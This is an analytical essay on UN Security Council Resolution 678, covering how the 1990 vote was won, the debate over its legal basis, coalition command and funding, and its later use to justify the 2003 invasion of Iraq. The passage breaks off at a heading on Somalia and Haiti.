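The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 678 (1990)* on 29 November 1990. The operative part has five short paragraphs. In the first, the Council demanded that Iraq comply with all the earlier resolutions and allowed it "one final opportunity, as a pause of goodwill". The second contains the authorization.

The Council gave the permission to "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait". It did not list these states and, unlike in 1950, did not name the United States. Since a state had to cooperate with the exiled Kuwaiti government to qualify, the phrase formally let that government decide who could take part, although it depended on the United States to get its country back.

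These states could use "all necessary means". Weston (1991), in *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making*, points out that the Council never explicitly authorized force. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had not wanted the text to mention force. James Baker, the US secretary of state, chaired the meeting and made clear in his speech that the phrase covered it.

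The Council authorized force for two purposes. The first was "to uphold and implement" Resolution 660 and all the relevant resolutions after it. Resolution 660 required Iraq to leave Kuwait, and the later ones also dealt with hostages, diplomats, the annexation and Iraq's liability for damage. The second purpose was to restore "international peace and security in the area", the same phrase that had helped justify the coalition's advance across the 38th parallel in Korea. The Council did not define the area or explain how anyone would know that peace had returned.

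Iraq had until 15 January 1991, 47 days after the vote, to comply in full. After that, the coalition could attack without another vote, and the Council had set no end date for the authorization.

In the third paragraph of the resolution, the Council asked all states to give "appropriate support", which could mean bases, overflight or money, but did not require them to help. In the fourth, it asked the participating states to keep it "regularly informed", but set no schedule and did not list what they should report. In the fifth, it kept the matter on its agenda.

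Resolution 678 did not provide for a UN commander, a UN flag, a role for the Military Staff Committee or a sunset clause. In Resolution 665 the Council had at least required naval measures to fit the circumstances. In Resolution 678 its only limit on weapons, targets or territory was the word "necessary", and it left the coalition to judge what was necessary. The general law of war still applied.

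### Twelve votes and how Washington won them

The Council adopted the resolution by 12 votes to 2, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. The United States could have lost three supporters and still had the nine votes it needed, so a Soviet or Chinese veto was a greater danger than a shortage of votes.

The Soviet Union sponsored the draft with Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States after obtaining changes in return. Washington had first suggested a deadline of 1 January, but Gorbachev wanted a later one. The "pause of goodwill" and the indirect wording about force also made the text easier for Moscow to accept. The United States had meanwhile obtained a Saudi commitment of $1 billion in aid to get the Soviets through the winter.

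China disliked resolutions that allowed force against a state, but it wanted to end the isolation that had followed its killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Washington invited the Chinese foreign minister for a visit just before the vote. On 4 December, five days after the vote, the World Bank approved a loan of $114 million to China. Weston raises the possibility that pressure had made China's abstention involuntary, in which case it might count as a veto and Resolution 678 would be illegal. This seems far-fetched, because China never claimed to have cast a veto, and governments trade favors for votes so often that the same objection would apply to much of the Council's record.

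Yemen held the only Arab seat on the Council. According to press reports that Weston cites, the United States offered to back a draft resolution appointing an ombudsman for Palestinians in the territories occupied by Israel if Yemen voted for Resolution 678. Yemen voted no, and the Council never approved the ombudsman. US diplomats told the Yemenis that it "was the most expensive no vote you ever cast". Washington then stopped more than $70 million in aid. Saudi Arabia drove out hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers in the same months, but it had begun before the vote because of Yemen's general stance on the crisis. Three weeks after the vote, the Security Council sent the Secretary-General a list of eighteen states, including Yemen, that had asked for help with the cost of the embargo.

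States outside the Council gained too. The United States forgave Egypt's military debt. In late November Bush met the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, although the State Department still listed Syria as a supporter of terrorism. Iraqi officials complained of bribery. In March 1991, MERIP's *The Use and Abuse of the UN in the Gulf Crisis* argued that Washington had used "massive economic inducements" to bring in other states before Arab governments had a proper chance to settle the crisis. It also reported a widespread view that the West cared mainly about oil.

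It is hard to say how much the favors and threats mattered. Five of the twelve resolutions passed unanimously, including the one that declared the annexation void, so even Cuba and Yemen opposed what Iraq had done. Condemning the invasion didn't require favors or threats, but winning support for a war may have. Weston argues that few states could have afforded the treatment that Yemen received. But Yemen lost its US aid after the vote, so the loss could have influenced other members only if they expected it. Researchers have since looked for a general link between US aid and votes in the Council.

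### The argument over the legal basis

In Resolution 678, the Council cited Chapter VII without naming an article, as it usually did. Lawyers therefore had to work out where its power to authorize force came from, and they began to disagree before the fighting ended.

Article 42, on military action, seems the obvious legal basis for Resolution 678, but states had never concluded the Article 43 agreements that were to supply the troops. Article 106, on transitional arrangements, refers to agreements that would enable the Council "to begin the exercise of its responsibilities under Article 42". Weston takes this as explicit proof that the Council cannot use Article 42 without the agreements. Secretary-General Trygve Lie had said much the same in 1948. Schachter agrees that Article 106 suggests such a link, but answers that nothing in Articles 42 to 45 stops states from volunteering forces to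 carry out the Council's resolutions. In 1962, the International Court of Justice had also rejected the idea that the Council was powerless in an emergency without the agreements.

Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's chief lawyer, ruled out Article 42 for a different reason: the UN did not control the war. At a conference in April 1991 he said that the resolution had not provided for collective enforcement "by the United Nations, let alone under its command". De Wet and Wood later read the article more broadly.

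Eugene Rostow thought Kuwait, like Korea, was a case of collective self-defense, and Schachter thought self-defense could explain the resolution. Iraq had attacked Kuwait, Kuwait had asked for help, and the Council had affirmed the right of self-defense in Resolution 661. But Article 51 preserves that right only "until" the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. One could argue that the embargo was such a measure and the right had lapsed. The usual reply is that measures cannot have been the necessary ones if they failed to free the victim.

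Weston also objected that by January 1991 governments had deliberated for more than five months. In a dispute of the 1840s, the US secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that self-defense required a need that left "no moment for deliberation", and Weston treats this as a general test. The test fits poorly here because Webster was writing about an attack that had not yet happened, while Iraq was still occupying all of Kuwait. A strict reading would also reward any invader who completed a conquest before help arrived.

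Other lawyers thought the Council did not have to base its decision on a single article, because Chapter VII as a whole implies a power to authorize force and the Council's practice has confirmed it. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, regarded the operation as enforcement and not merely self-defense, since the Council had allowed aims beyond the rescue of Kuwait. *The legality of the use of force against Iraq in 2003* describes the authorization as a new formula for collective action. There were a few precedents, including the oil embargo on Rhodesia in 1966 and Resolution 665 itself. Korea was a weaker one, because the Council had only recommended action there.

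Self-defense probably made it lawful to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, even without Resolution 678, but it does not account well for the rest of the resolution's text. A right to defend Kuwait could justify attacks on Iraqi territory that were needed to free Kuwait. It would be hard to stretch into a right to impose a lasting peace on the region, so the coalition needed the Council's authorization to do that.

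The choice of legal basis also affected who could stop the war. If the coalition had fought in self-defense, its right to fight would have ended once Kuwait was safe, whatever the Council did. Resolution 678 had no end date, so its authorization could outlast the emergency, and the United States and Britain relied on it for years after Kuwait was free.

The legal basis for the war also affected whether a veto could have made it unlawful. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell suggested that if a permanent member had vetoed Resolution 678, the coalition could not have fought in self-defense either. Schachter called this "clearly wrong", because a veto stops the Council from acting but does not remove a right states already have. If he was right, the United States could lawfully have gone to war after a Soviet veto, and the Soviet government knew that blocking the resolution might not prevent the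 war.

Classifying the war as UN enforcement could have weakened the protection of civilians. In 1952 a committee of American international lawyers argued that the UN need not consider itself bound by all the laws of war. By 1991 few lawyers still thought so, and Schachter treated the duty to distinguish between civilians and military targets as binding on everyone.

Weston complained mainly that the Council had made the legal basis so hard to identify. He wrote that it had "eschewed direct UN responsibility and accountability" in favor of a war controlled almost entirely by the United States, and he called the result a "dubious precedent". But the vagueness allowed governments that disagreed about the law to vote for the same text.

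### Who commanded, who fought and who paid

The bombing began on the night of 16 to 17 January 1991, less than a day after the deadline. More than thirty countries had joined the coalition by then, but no single officer commanded all of it. General Norman Schwarzkopf led the US forces and reported to the US secretary of defense and the president. A Saudi general, Prince Khalid bin Sultan, commanded the Arab and other Muslim contingents. Officers from both headquarters worked in a joint coordination center. British and, eventually, French ground troops came under US tactical control, but both governments kept the final say over their own forces.

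This divided command suited Saudi Arabia, whose rulers did not want Arab troops under an American general in the country with Islam's holiest sites. But the American general had more influence than his counterpart. US officers planned the ground offensive, and a US Air Force general issued the daily list of targets for nearly all coalition aircraft.

The United States had about 540,000 troops in the region at the peak, more than two-thirds of the coalition's total. Britain sent over 40,000, Egypt more than 30,000, and France and Syria around 15,000 each. US aircraft flew more than 80 percent of the coalition's missions. Kuwait depended on foreign troops even more than South Korea had in the Korean War. South Korea had eventually supplied most of the soldiers on its side, but Kuwait lost nearly all its army in the first two days of the invasion.

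The US Defense Department estimated the war's extra cost to the United States at about $61 billion. Other governments covered about $54 billion of that in cash, fuel, transport and other goods.

| Who covered the US costs | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 |
| Kuwait | 16.1 |
| Japan | 10.0 |
| Germany | 6.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 |
| South Korea and others | 0.4 |
| United States | about 7 |

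Japan and Germany, whose constitutions were widely thought to bar them from fighting in the Gulf, together paid more than a quarter of the war's cost. The UN paid for none of the operation, so it could not restrain the coalition by withholding money. The donors could in theory have done so, but they pledged most of their money with few conditions on how the United States should fight.

The states that provided territory and troops had more influence. The coalition needed Saudi Arabia's consent because it could hardly have attacked without Saudi bases. In November 1990 the Saudi and US governments agreed that US commanders would control US forces in an offensive, but that political leaders in both countries had to approve the offensive first. Egypt and Syria were willing to fight in Kuwait but not to invade Iraq. The United States also kept Israel out of the war when Iraq fired missiles at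 Israeli cities, because it feared that Arab governments would leave the coalition if Israel fought. Weston notes that those attacks could have given the United States a new claim to act in collective self-defense, this time of Israel, beyond anything in Resolution 678.

The French defense minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, resigned on 29 January because he thought the war was moving away from the UN's aims, but France stayed in the coalition. His resignation suggests that the participants themselves worried about this shift, though a government that objected could do little more than leave the coalition.

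### The Council during the war

Coalition governments wrote to the Council about operations that national leaders had already decided on, and the Council had no staff of its own to check the letters. In January its president, Bagbeni Adeito Nzengeya of Zaire, reportedly promised to allow informal discussion of a peace initiative by the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union insisted that the Council take no action until Iraq showed signs of giving way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War* column. The Council did not formally meet on the war until mid-February, and then behind closed doors.

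On 22 February Iraq accepted a Soviet peace plan that called for its withdrawal from Kuwait but would also have ended the sanctions and set aside the other resolutions. Bush rejected the plan and gave Iraq until noon the next day to start pulling out. The coalition launched its ground offensive on 24 February. Bush had a reasonable argument from the text, since Resolution 678 demanded full compliance and the Soviet plan offered less. Even so, the US president decided whether Iraq's offer was good enough, without a Council vote.

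In December, a spokesman for Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar said there was little prospect for diplomacy until "the American interest runs its course". Pérez de Cuéllar flew to Baghdad just before the deadline but failed to persuade Saddam Hussein to withdraw. A few days into the war, he said there was not much the UN could now do about the crisis, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Iraq accused Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of personal responsibility for "indiscriminate and deliberate bombing", although he had no authority over the coalition's choice of targets. He rejected the charge in a letter (the Los Angeles Times carried both the accusation and his reply). When coalition aircraft bombed the highway from Baghdad to Amman, which refugees were using to reach Jordan, he publicly condemned the raids. According to the Los Angeles Times, the State Department answered that Jordanian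 drivers were using the road to break the embargo and that Iraq was mixing military equipment with civilian convoys.

On 13 February US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed about 400 civilians. The US government said it had identified the building as a military command post. Neither Resolution 678 nor any other Council decision gave the survivors a way to file complaints against the coalition. The Council had already told Iraq that it was liable for the damage from its invasion, and later set up a system to pay Iraq's victims, but it created nothing similar for people the coalition had harmed.

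Martti Ahtisaari, a senior UN official, visited Iraq in March and described the damage to its infrastructure as "near-apocalyptic". Schachter found the devastation of civilian life troubling, though he thought the collective response had renewed hope in the Charter. Much of the damage was to power stations and other facilities that served both the army and the public. Lawyers still argue about whether all of it was necessary to free Kuwait, and the Council had given them no narrower standard than "all necessary means".

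Pérez de Cuéllar said repeatedly that this was not a UN war. The Council had authorized it, but the UN did not control the operations, and the troops did not fight under the UN flag. After the victory he told European politicians that General Schwarzkopf had not worn a blue helmet. The description was accurate, and it distanced the UN from the bombing. But the UN could not disown the war completely, since coalition governments had justified the war to their voters by citing the Council's vote.

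### Could another arrangement have freed Kuwait?

Supporters of the coalition answered that only the United States could have moved half a million troops to the Gulf and defeated Iraq's large army. A UN commander would have needed US aircraft, intelligence and transport, and Washington would not have handed them over. UN peacekeeping could not have replaced the coalition because it relied on the consent of the parties, and Iraq would not have consented to a force sent to expel it.

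Pérez de Cuéllar largely accepted this. In his annual report of September 1991 he wrote that the arrangement had seemed unavoidable, given the cost and demands of modern warfare. He also asked governments to think about how the Council could check in future that a force it had authorized was fighting proportionately and obeying the law of war.

The case for US leadership is strong, but US leadership did not require such an open mandate. The Council could have allowed the same coalition to fight under the same generals and still required reports every two weeks, or ended the authorization after six months unless it voted to renew it. Regular reports would have carried much less risk than a deadline, which Iraq might have tried to outlast.

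Council members had some leverage to seek such terms in November 1990, because the United States wanted the resolution for the sake of its allies and Congress. The Soviet Union had already secured changes to the text. But the United States could threaten to act under Article 51 instead, and the Soviet Union had other things to ask for. Once the Council had voted, the United States could veto any new conditions.

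### Washington stops the war

The ground offensive lasted about a hundred hours. By 27 February Iraqi forces were fleeing Kuwait, and Bush met his advisers at the White House to discuss when to stop. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the coalition had achieved its aims and worried about how pictures of further killing would look. Schwarzkopf agreed by telephone. That evening Bush announced that the coalition would suspend its attacks at midnight Washington time. The allies learned of the decision by telephone, and the Council took no part in it.

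Bush did not send the army to Baghdad. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that occupying Iraq would have broken up the coalition and exceeded the UN's mandate. They also had practical reasons, including the prospect of having to govern Iraq, so the mandate was probably not decisive, but it gave them a respectable reason to stop. The coalition in Korea had gone on to invade the North and ended up at war with China.

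Schwarzkopf and Prince Khalid met Iraqi generals on 3 March to settle the military terms. The Council resumed a central role by drawing up the conditions for a formal ceasefire, which took effect on 11 April, according to the United Nations' yearbook for 1991. By then the coalition had completed the task for which most Council members had voted in November, but the Council had not repealed the authorization.

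## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: the authorization that did not expire

Kuwait was free by the end of February 1991, but the United States and Britain kept citing Resolution 678 for another twelve years. They used it to justify bombing Iraq several times and, in March 2003, invading the country and overthrowing its government. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* counts 39 Security Council resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002. None of them repealed Resolution 678 or set an end date for it.

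### The resolutions that ended the fighting

On 2 March 1991, two days after the coalition stopped its attacks, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 686 (1991) by 11 votes to 1. Cuba voted against, and China, India and Yemen abstained. The resolution required Iraq to cancel the annexation of Kuwait, accept liability in principle for the damage, release its prisoners, begin returning stolen property and cease hostile acts. The Council recognized that the authorization in Resolution 678 would "remain valid" for as long as Iraq needed to meet these demands.

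A month later, on 3 April, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* by 12 votes to 1. Cuba again voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The 34-paragraph resolution set out the full ceasefire settlement. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers and its nuclear weapons material, and inspectors from a new UN commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that it did. Iraq could not export oil freely until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

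Lawyers later argued mainly about three paragraphs of Resolution 687. In paragraph 1 the Council affirmed its earlier resolutions, including 678, "except as expressly changed below". In paragraph 33 it declared that, once Iraq accepted the terms, a formal ceasefire would apply between Iraq on one side and Kuwait and the states cooperating with Kuwait on the other. In paragraph 34 it decided to take "such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution and secure peace in the region. The resolution neither repeated the March statement that the authorization remained valid nor cancelled the authorization.

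When the Council confirmed Iraq's acceptance on 11 April, the press reported that the war was over, for example in the Los Angeles Times article *With 5-Paragraph Letter, U.N. Formally Ends War* (1991).

### Twelve years of air power

In the spring of 1991 Iraqi troops crushed a Kurdish uprising, and hundreds of thousands of people fled toward Turkey and Iran. The Council condemned the repression in Resolution 688 on 5 April but did not authorize force. American, British, French, Dutch and German troops nonetheless set up a protected zone for the Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition also banned Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel. In August 1992 Britain, France and the United States added a second no-fly zone, south of the 32nd parallel, to protect Shiite Muslims.

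Mary Ellen O'Connell, in an addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003), explains how US and British government lawyers used Resolution 678 to justify the protected zone. In that resolution the Council had authorized force to restore peace and security "in the area", and in Resolution 688 it described the repression as a threat to peace and security in the region. The two governments read the resolutions together and defended the no-fly zones similarly. O'Connell allows that the Council may have acquiesced in the zones.

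Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *Bypassing the Security Council*, reject the idea that the Council can authorize force by acquiescing. A permanent member that abstains chooses to let a resolution pass, but a Council that fails to condemn a use of force has not necessarily chosen to allow it. Lobel and Ratner think treating the Council's silence as permission "fosters abdication". Silence is especially weak evidence of permission here because three of the states enforcing the no-fly zones could have vetoed a condemnation.

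The Council came closest to supporting the use of force in January 1993, when Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. Its president found Iraq in "material breach" of Resolution 687 and warned of "serious consequences". American, British and French aircraft then bombed air defenses in southern Iraq. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678. His statement remains some of the best evidence for the US and British view. But after US missiles destroyed a nuclear facility near Baghdad on 17 January, France said the United States had gone beyond the UN's resolutions.

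President Bill Clinton ordered three more attacks. In June 1993 US missiles hit Iraq's intelligence headquarters after a failed plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. Clinton presented that strike as a response to an attack on the United States, so he did not need Resolution 678. After Iraqi troops stormed the Kurdish city of Irbil on 31 August 1996, the United States bombed air defenses in the south in September and extended the southern no-fly zone to the 33rd parallel. It cited Resolutions 678, 687 and 688, according to the US Justice Department opinion *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002).

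The largest attack before 2003 grew out of a long dispute over inspections. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and obtained a promise of access for the inspectors, which the Council endorsed in Resolution 1154. The United States had been threatening to attack, but China, France and Russia said it could not do so without a new Council decision. Lobel and Ratner note that Egypt, Syria and Pakistan, which had all sent troops to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, also opposed an attack.

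Iraq stopped cooperating in October, and in November the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. On 16 December, the day after the chief inspector reported that Iraq was still obstructing his work, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox. They bombed about a hundred targets over seventy hours without asking the Council for a vote.

In the Council's debate that day, Japan supported the strikes along with Britain and the United States. According to Yoo's *International Law and the War in Iraq* (2003), Russia, China, Brazil, Costa Rica, Gabon, Gambia, Kenya and Sweden spoke against them. These eight were a majority of the fifteen members, and O'Connell writes that a majority condemned the action as unlawful, but by Yoo's account some of the eight were only calling for a peaceful settlement. Even without the British and American vetoes, eight votes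 would have been one short of the nine needed to pass a resolution.

### Resolution 1441 and the failed second resolution

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush, whose father had been president during the war over Kuwait, turned his attention to Iraq. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted to go through the UN. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Blair's foreign policy adviser told Bush that Britain could not take part in any action unless it went through the UN. Bush decided on 7 September 2002 to take the matter back to the Council.

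In its opinion of 23 October, the US Justice Department told the Bush White House that no new resolution was necessary because the Council had already authorized force. It added that anticipatory self-defense, meaning force used before an attack has happened, could justify a war even without Council authorization.

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November, after eight weeks of negotiation. It found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", gave it "a final opportunity" to disarm and strengthened the inspectors' powers. If the inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet at once "to consider the situation". The Council also reminded Iraq that it had warned of "serious consequences".

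Neither side got the wording it wanted in Resolution 1441. The United States had sought the phrase "all necessary means". France and Russia wanted the Council to decide on any use of force, but the text required it only to meet and consider the situation. Byers (2004) argues in *Agreeing to Disagree* that the diplomats left the resolution ambiguous on purpose. Governments that opposed a war could hope to prevent or delay it, and Britain gained a legal argument it could offer a skeptical public. Byers also thinks the ambiguity protected the general rules on force, since the United States could claim to be following them even if it invaded.

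The arguments centered on "automaticity", the idea that an Iraqi breach would by itself permit an attack. China, France and Russia declared jointly that the resolution excluded any automaticity in the use of force. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed but added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing the UN's resolutions. All five permanent members rejected automaticity on the day of the vote. Four months later, the United States and Britain went to war without another Council decision.

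Inspectors returned in November 2002. In February 2003 Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a second resolution, which would have declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Only Bulgaria openly joined the three sponsors, so they were five votes short, and President Jacques Chirac said France would vote against. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March without a vote.

The French ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, had privately urged the White House weeks earlier to drop the second resolution. According to a Financial Times report cited by Byers, Levitte said that a war without a new resolution would be legally "hazy", but that a failed attempt to get one would remove any doubt. Kirgis writes that asking for a second resolution could suggest that the sponsors knew they needed one, or only that they wanted to exhaust every option, as the US government said.

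The invasion began on 20 March, Iraqi time. In letters to the Council that day, Britain said it was enforcing Iraq's duty to disarm. The United States said Iraq's breaches had removed the basis of the ceasefire and revived the authorization in Resolution 678. It also claimed to be defending itself and the international community.

### The revival argument, step by step

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, published the best-known version of the argument on 17 March 2003. He set it out in nine points, which come down to a short chain:

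1. In Resolution 678 the Council authorized force to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 it suspended that authorization on conditions, including disarmament, but did not end it.
3. A material breach of those conditions lifts the suspension, and in Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach.

On this view, Iraq's failure to take its final opportunity met the last condition for using force, and the Council had promised only to discuss that failure. William Taft and Todd Buchwald, lawyers at the US State Department, made a similar case in an article that year. They presented the invasion of Iraq as the last episode of a conflict that began when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

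The defenders have a reasonable case that Resolution 678 authorized more than the liberation of Kuwait. The Council listed restoring peace in the area as a separate purpose, and it later presented Iraq's disarmament as part of that purpose. O'Connell replies that Iraq had no disarmament obligations when the Council adopted the resolution, and that US officials acknowledged in 1991 that the coalition had authority only to free Kuwait and provide security in the area.

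Lobel and Ratner would read such broad phrases narrowly, so that states could fight only for aims the Council had clearly intended. Otherwise a coalition could expand its own mandate. In January 1991 Malaysia, which had voted for Resolution 678 as a Council member, already worried that coalition members were treating it as a "blank cheque".

Overthrowing the Iraqi government is harder to fit within the authorization than disarming Iraq. The Council affirmed Iraq's "political independence" in Resolution 687. The Iraq Inquiry found that British ministers had received advice in 2002 that regime change would be unlawful, and Britain accordingly gave disarmament as the aim in its letter of March 2003. It therefore had to argue that Iraq could not be disarmed while Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

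Paragraph 1 of Resolution 687 is the best textual support for the view that the resolution suspended the authorization to use force rather than ending it. In that paragraph, the Council affirmed Resolution 678 and did not expressly change it. The US Justice Department also relied on Resolution 949 of 1994, in which the Council reaffirmed the paragraph of Resolution 678 that authorized force. But Iraqi troops were then massing near Kuwait, so the reaffirmation may not cover disarmament. Yoo cites resolutions on Bosnia, Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti in which the Council did say when a mission or an authorization would end. All of them date from 1994 or later, so they are weak evidence of what the Council meant in 1991.

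Critics can point to the contrast between Resolutions 686 and 687. In Resolution 686, adopted in March 1991, the Council expressly kept the authorization in force for a limited period and a short list of tasks. It included no such provision in Resolution 687, adopted in April, and in paragraph 34 it reserved further steps for itself. Even when it guaranteed Iraq's border with Kuwait, it promised that the Council would take "all necessary measures". If states needed a Council decision before fighting to protect that border, it would be odd if they could invade Iraq over its weapons without one.

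By 2002 Iraq had still not returned all of Kuwait's property or accounted for all the missing people, and the Council complained of both in Resolution 1441. A defender could argue that the period set in Resolution 686 therefore never ended. But the members who voted in March 1991 can hardly have intended permission for a full-scale war to last because archives were still missing.

Governments also disagreed about who had made the ceasefire with Iraq. Critics say the Council did, so individual states could not cancel it. Paragraph 33 names the coalition states, which supports the defenders' view, but the Council wrote the terms and confirmed that they had taken effect.

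**Who could lift the suspension.** Yoo draws on the law of treaties, under which a state especially affected by a material breach may suspend a treaty between itself and the offender. He also cites rules of war from 1907 that let one side resume fighting after a serious violation of an armistice. In his view, the raids of 1993 and 1998 followed the same logic, and Iraq had fair warning because the phrase "serious consequences" had preceded force before.

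O'Connell objects that Council resolutions are not treaties. The Council imposes them whether or not a state agrees, and only the Council can change or end them. The rules of 1907 also date from before international law generally prohibited war, as the Charter now does. She asks when Resolution 687 is supposed to have lapsed, since the United States and Britain were still demanding in March 2003 that Iraq obey it. The Council had found a material breach by August 1991. If a breach was enough to revive the authorization, any coalition member could have resumed the war at almost any time in the next eleven years.

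There was evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, said that Iraq's weapons declaration contained no new evidence to settle the open questions, and Yoo lists witnesses whom Iraqi officials had threatened. But after the invasion, US-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The coalition governments had decided for themselves that Iraq was in breach, and the Council had no chance to correct them before the war.

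The argument is weakest where it lets individual states decide that a breach justifies war. The Council had formally kept control of the next steps, and most of its members said in 1998 or 2003 that they wanted to exercise that control. White (2004) argues in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* that a resolution expresses the will of the Council as a body, which is more than the sum of its members' wishes, and that members must not misconstrue it. Byers finds both sides' arguments at least plausible. His view is probably fair to the text of Resolution 1441, but permission to fight a major war should require more than a plausible reading.

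### Why the Council could not take the permission back

The Council could not simply settle the argument by repealing Resolution 678, because either Britain or the United States could veto a repeal. The American lawyer David Caron named this problem the "reverse veto" in 1993. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) reports that Caron did not think open-ended resolutions expired on their own.

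The voting rule is the same in both directions, but the effect is very different:

| What the Council wants to do | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize force | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Any one permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes |
| Leave an open-ended authorization in place | None | Nobody |
| End an open-ended authorization | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Any one permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes |

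In November 1990 the United States needed eight other votes, and no veto from the other four permanent members, to pass the resolution authorizing force against Iraq. Once it passed, the United States could veto any later resolution to end the authorization.

If all eleven Council members other than Britain, Bulgaria, Spain and the United States had voted in March 2003 to declare the authorization over, they would have had two more votes than the required nine, but either Britain or the United States could have vetoed the resolution. The group of four could not get a new authorization. The old text stayed in force with its meaning unsettled, and the states that wanted to use it could block any Council decision on what it meant.

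Galbraith writes that the reverse veto kept the Gulf War resolutions from repeal, and that the United States used the same power to prevent the Council from easing the sanctions on Iraq. But if Resolution 678 lapsed in law when the coalition finished its task, as critics argue, no repeal was needed, and the veto could not keep the authorization in force. The veto also does not explain why the other members accepted a text without an end date.

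Caron suggested that each resolution could state how many votes would end it, so that a large majority could override the permanent members. A sunset clause is simpler, because supporters of a war then have to win another vote to continue it. In Resolution 2231 of 2015, the Council let any state in the nuclear agreement with Iran start a thirty-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. The sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025.

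Galbraith doubts that the strongest states would accept a military authorization that was so easy to end. If any one permanent member could end an authorization, the United States might prefer to fight without a resolution and rely on self-defense or some other claim. The Council can therefore make authorizations easier to end only as far as the states it needs to do the fighting will agree.

### The inquiries and the question of control

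No international court ruled on the invasion. The official judgments came from national inquiries, which could not stop a war or punish anyone for starting one.

The Dutch government had supported the invasion politically but sent no troops to fight. A committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch supreme court, reported in January 2010 that the resolutions of the 1990s had given no mandate for the invasion. The committee found Resolution 1441 somewhat ambiguous, but concluded that it could not reasonably be read as letting individual states use force without the Council's authorization.

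The British inquiry, under John Chilcot, reported in July 2016. It took no position on whether the war was legal, which it said only a properly constituted court could decide, but it called how the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory". In mid-January 2003 Goldsmith had told Blair that Britain would need a further resolution. Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry* reports that his formal advice of 7 March still called a second resolution the "safest legal course", though he now thought there was a reasonable case without one. Within a week he had decided that the better view was that Britain could lawfully fight.

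Goldsmith's final view depended on Iraq having committed further breaches, so his office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair did so the next day. The legal argument, which began with a Council vote in 1990, therefore depended in the end on Blair's assurance to Goldsmith. Chilcot found "the precise basis" for Blair's decision unclear, according to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report into Iraq war reveals litany of bloody failures*. Chilcot also rejected Blair's claim to be upholding the Council's authority, and concluded that Britain had undermined that authority by going to war without majority support in the Council.

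In 2004 Annan agreed with an interviewer that the war was illegal, which brought the UN's relations with Washington to a new low, according to Chesterman's *Untied Nations?* (2025). Blix said the same year that the invading states had damaged the Council's authority and their own credibility. The United States and Britain still wanted the Council's help after the invasion. In May 2003 the Council recognized them as occupying powers in Resolution 1483, and it later authorized a multinational force for Iraq. It did not retroactively approve the invasion, but it had to deal with the governments that now controlled the country.

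The open authorization probably mattered more to Britain than to the United States. Blair's government needed a legal case before it could send troops, and Goldsmith built that case almost entirely on Resolution 678. If the Council had set an end date, Britain would have found it much harder to join the invasion. The Bush administration had a second justification and enough forces to fight without Britain. NATO had also bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization. An end date could have deprived the United States of a legal argument and perhaps of its most important ally, but it might not have prevented the war.

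## Limits written into later mandates, 1992 to 2011

Between 1992 and 2011 the Security Council authorized national forces to act in more than a dozen countries, mostly because of civil wars, famines and coups. Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, traces these authorizations partly to "euphoria" after Resolution 678. But Council members had also seen how little control that resolution left them. In later mandates they asked for reports by set dates, planned for UN troops to take over and, in Libya, banned an occupation.

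| Mandate | Led by | Purpose | End date | Reports | Banned methods | Handover to a UN force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, Resolution 794 (1992) | United States | Make relief work safe | None | Regular, the first within 15 days | None | May 1993 |
| Haiti, Resolution 940 (1994) | United States | Remove the military rulers, restore the elected government and keep order | None; the Council would decide when conditions allowed | Regular, the first within 7 days of deployment | None | March 1995 |
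| Bosnia, Resolution 1031 (1995) | NATO | Enforce the military terms of a peace agreement | Review after one year, with a view to ending the authorization | At least monthly, the first within 10 days | None | None; NATO took over from a UN force |
| East Timor, Resolution 1264 (1999) | Australia | Restore peace and security, protect the UN mission and help relief work | None; until UN peacekeepers arrived | Periodic, the first within 14 days | None | February 2000 |
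| Libya, Resolution 1973 (2011) | United States, then NATO | Protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone | None | States to report their measures at once; the Secretary-General within 7 days, then monthly | A foreign occupation force | None planned |

### Somalia and Haiti

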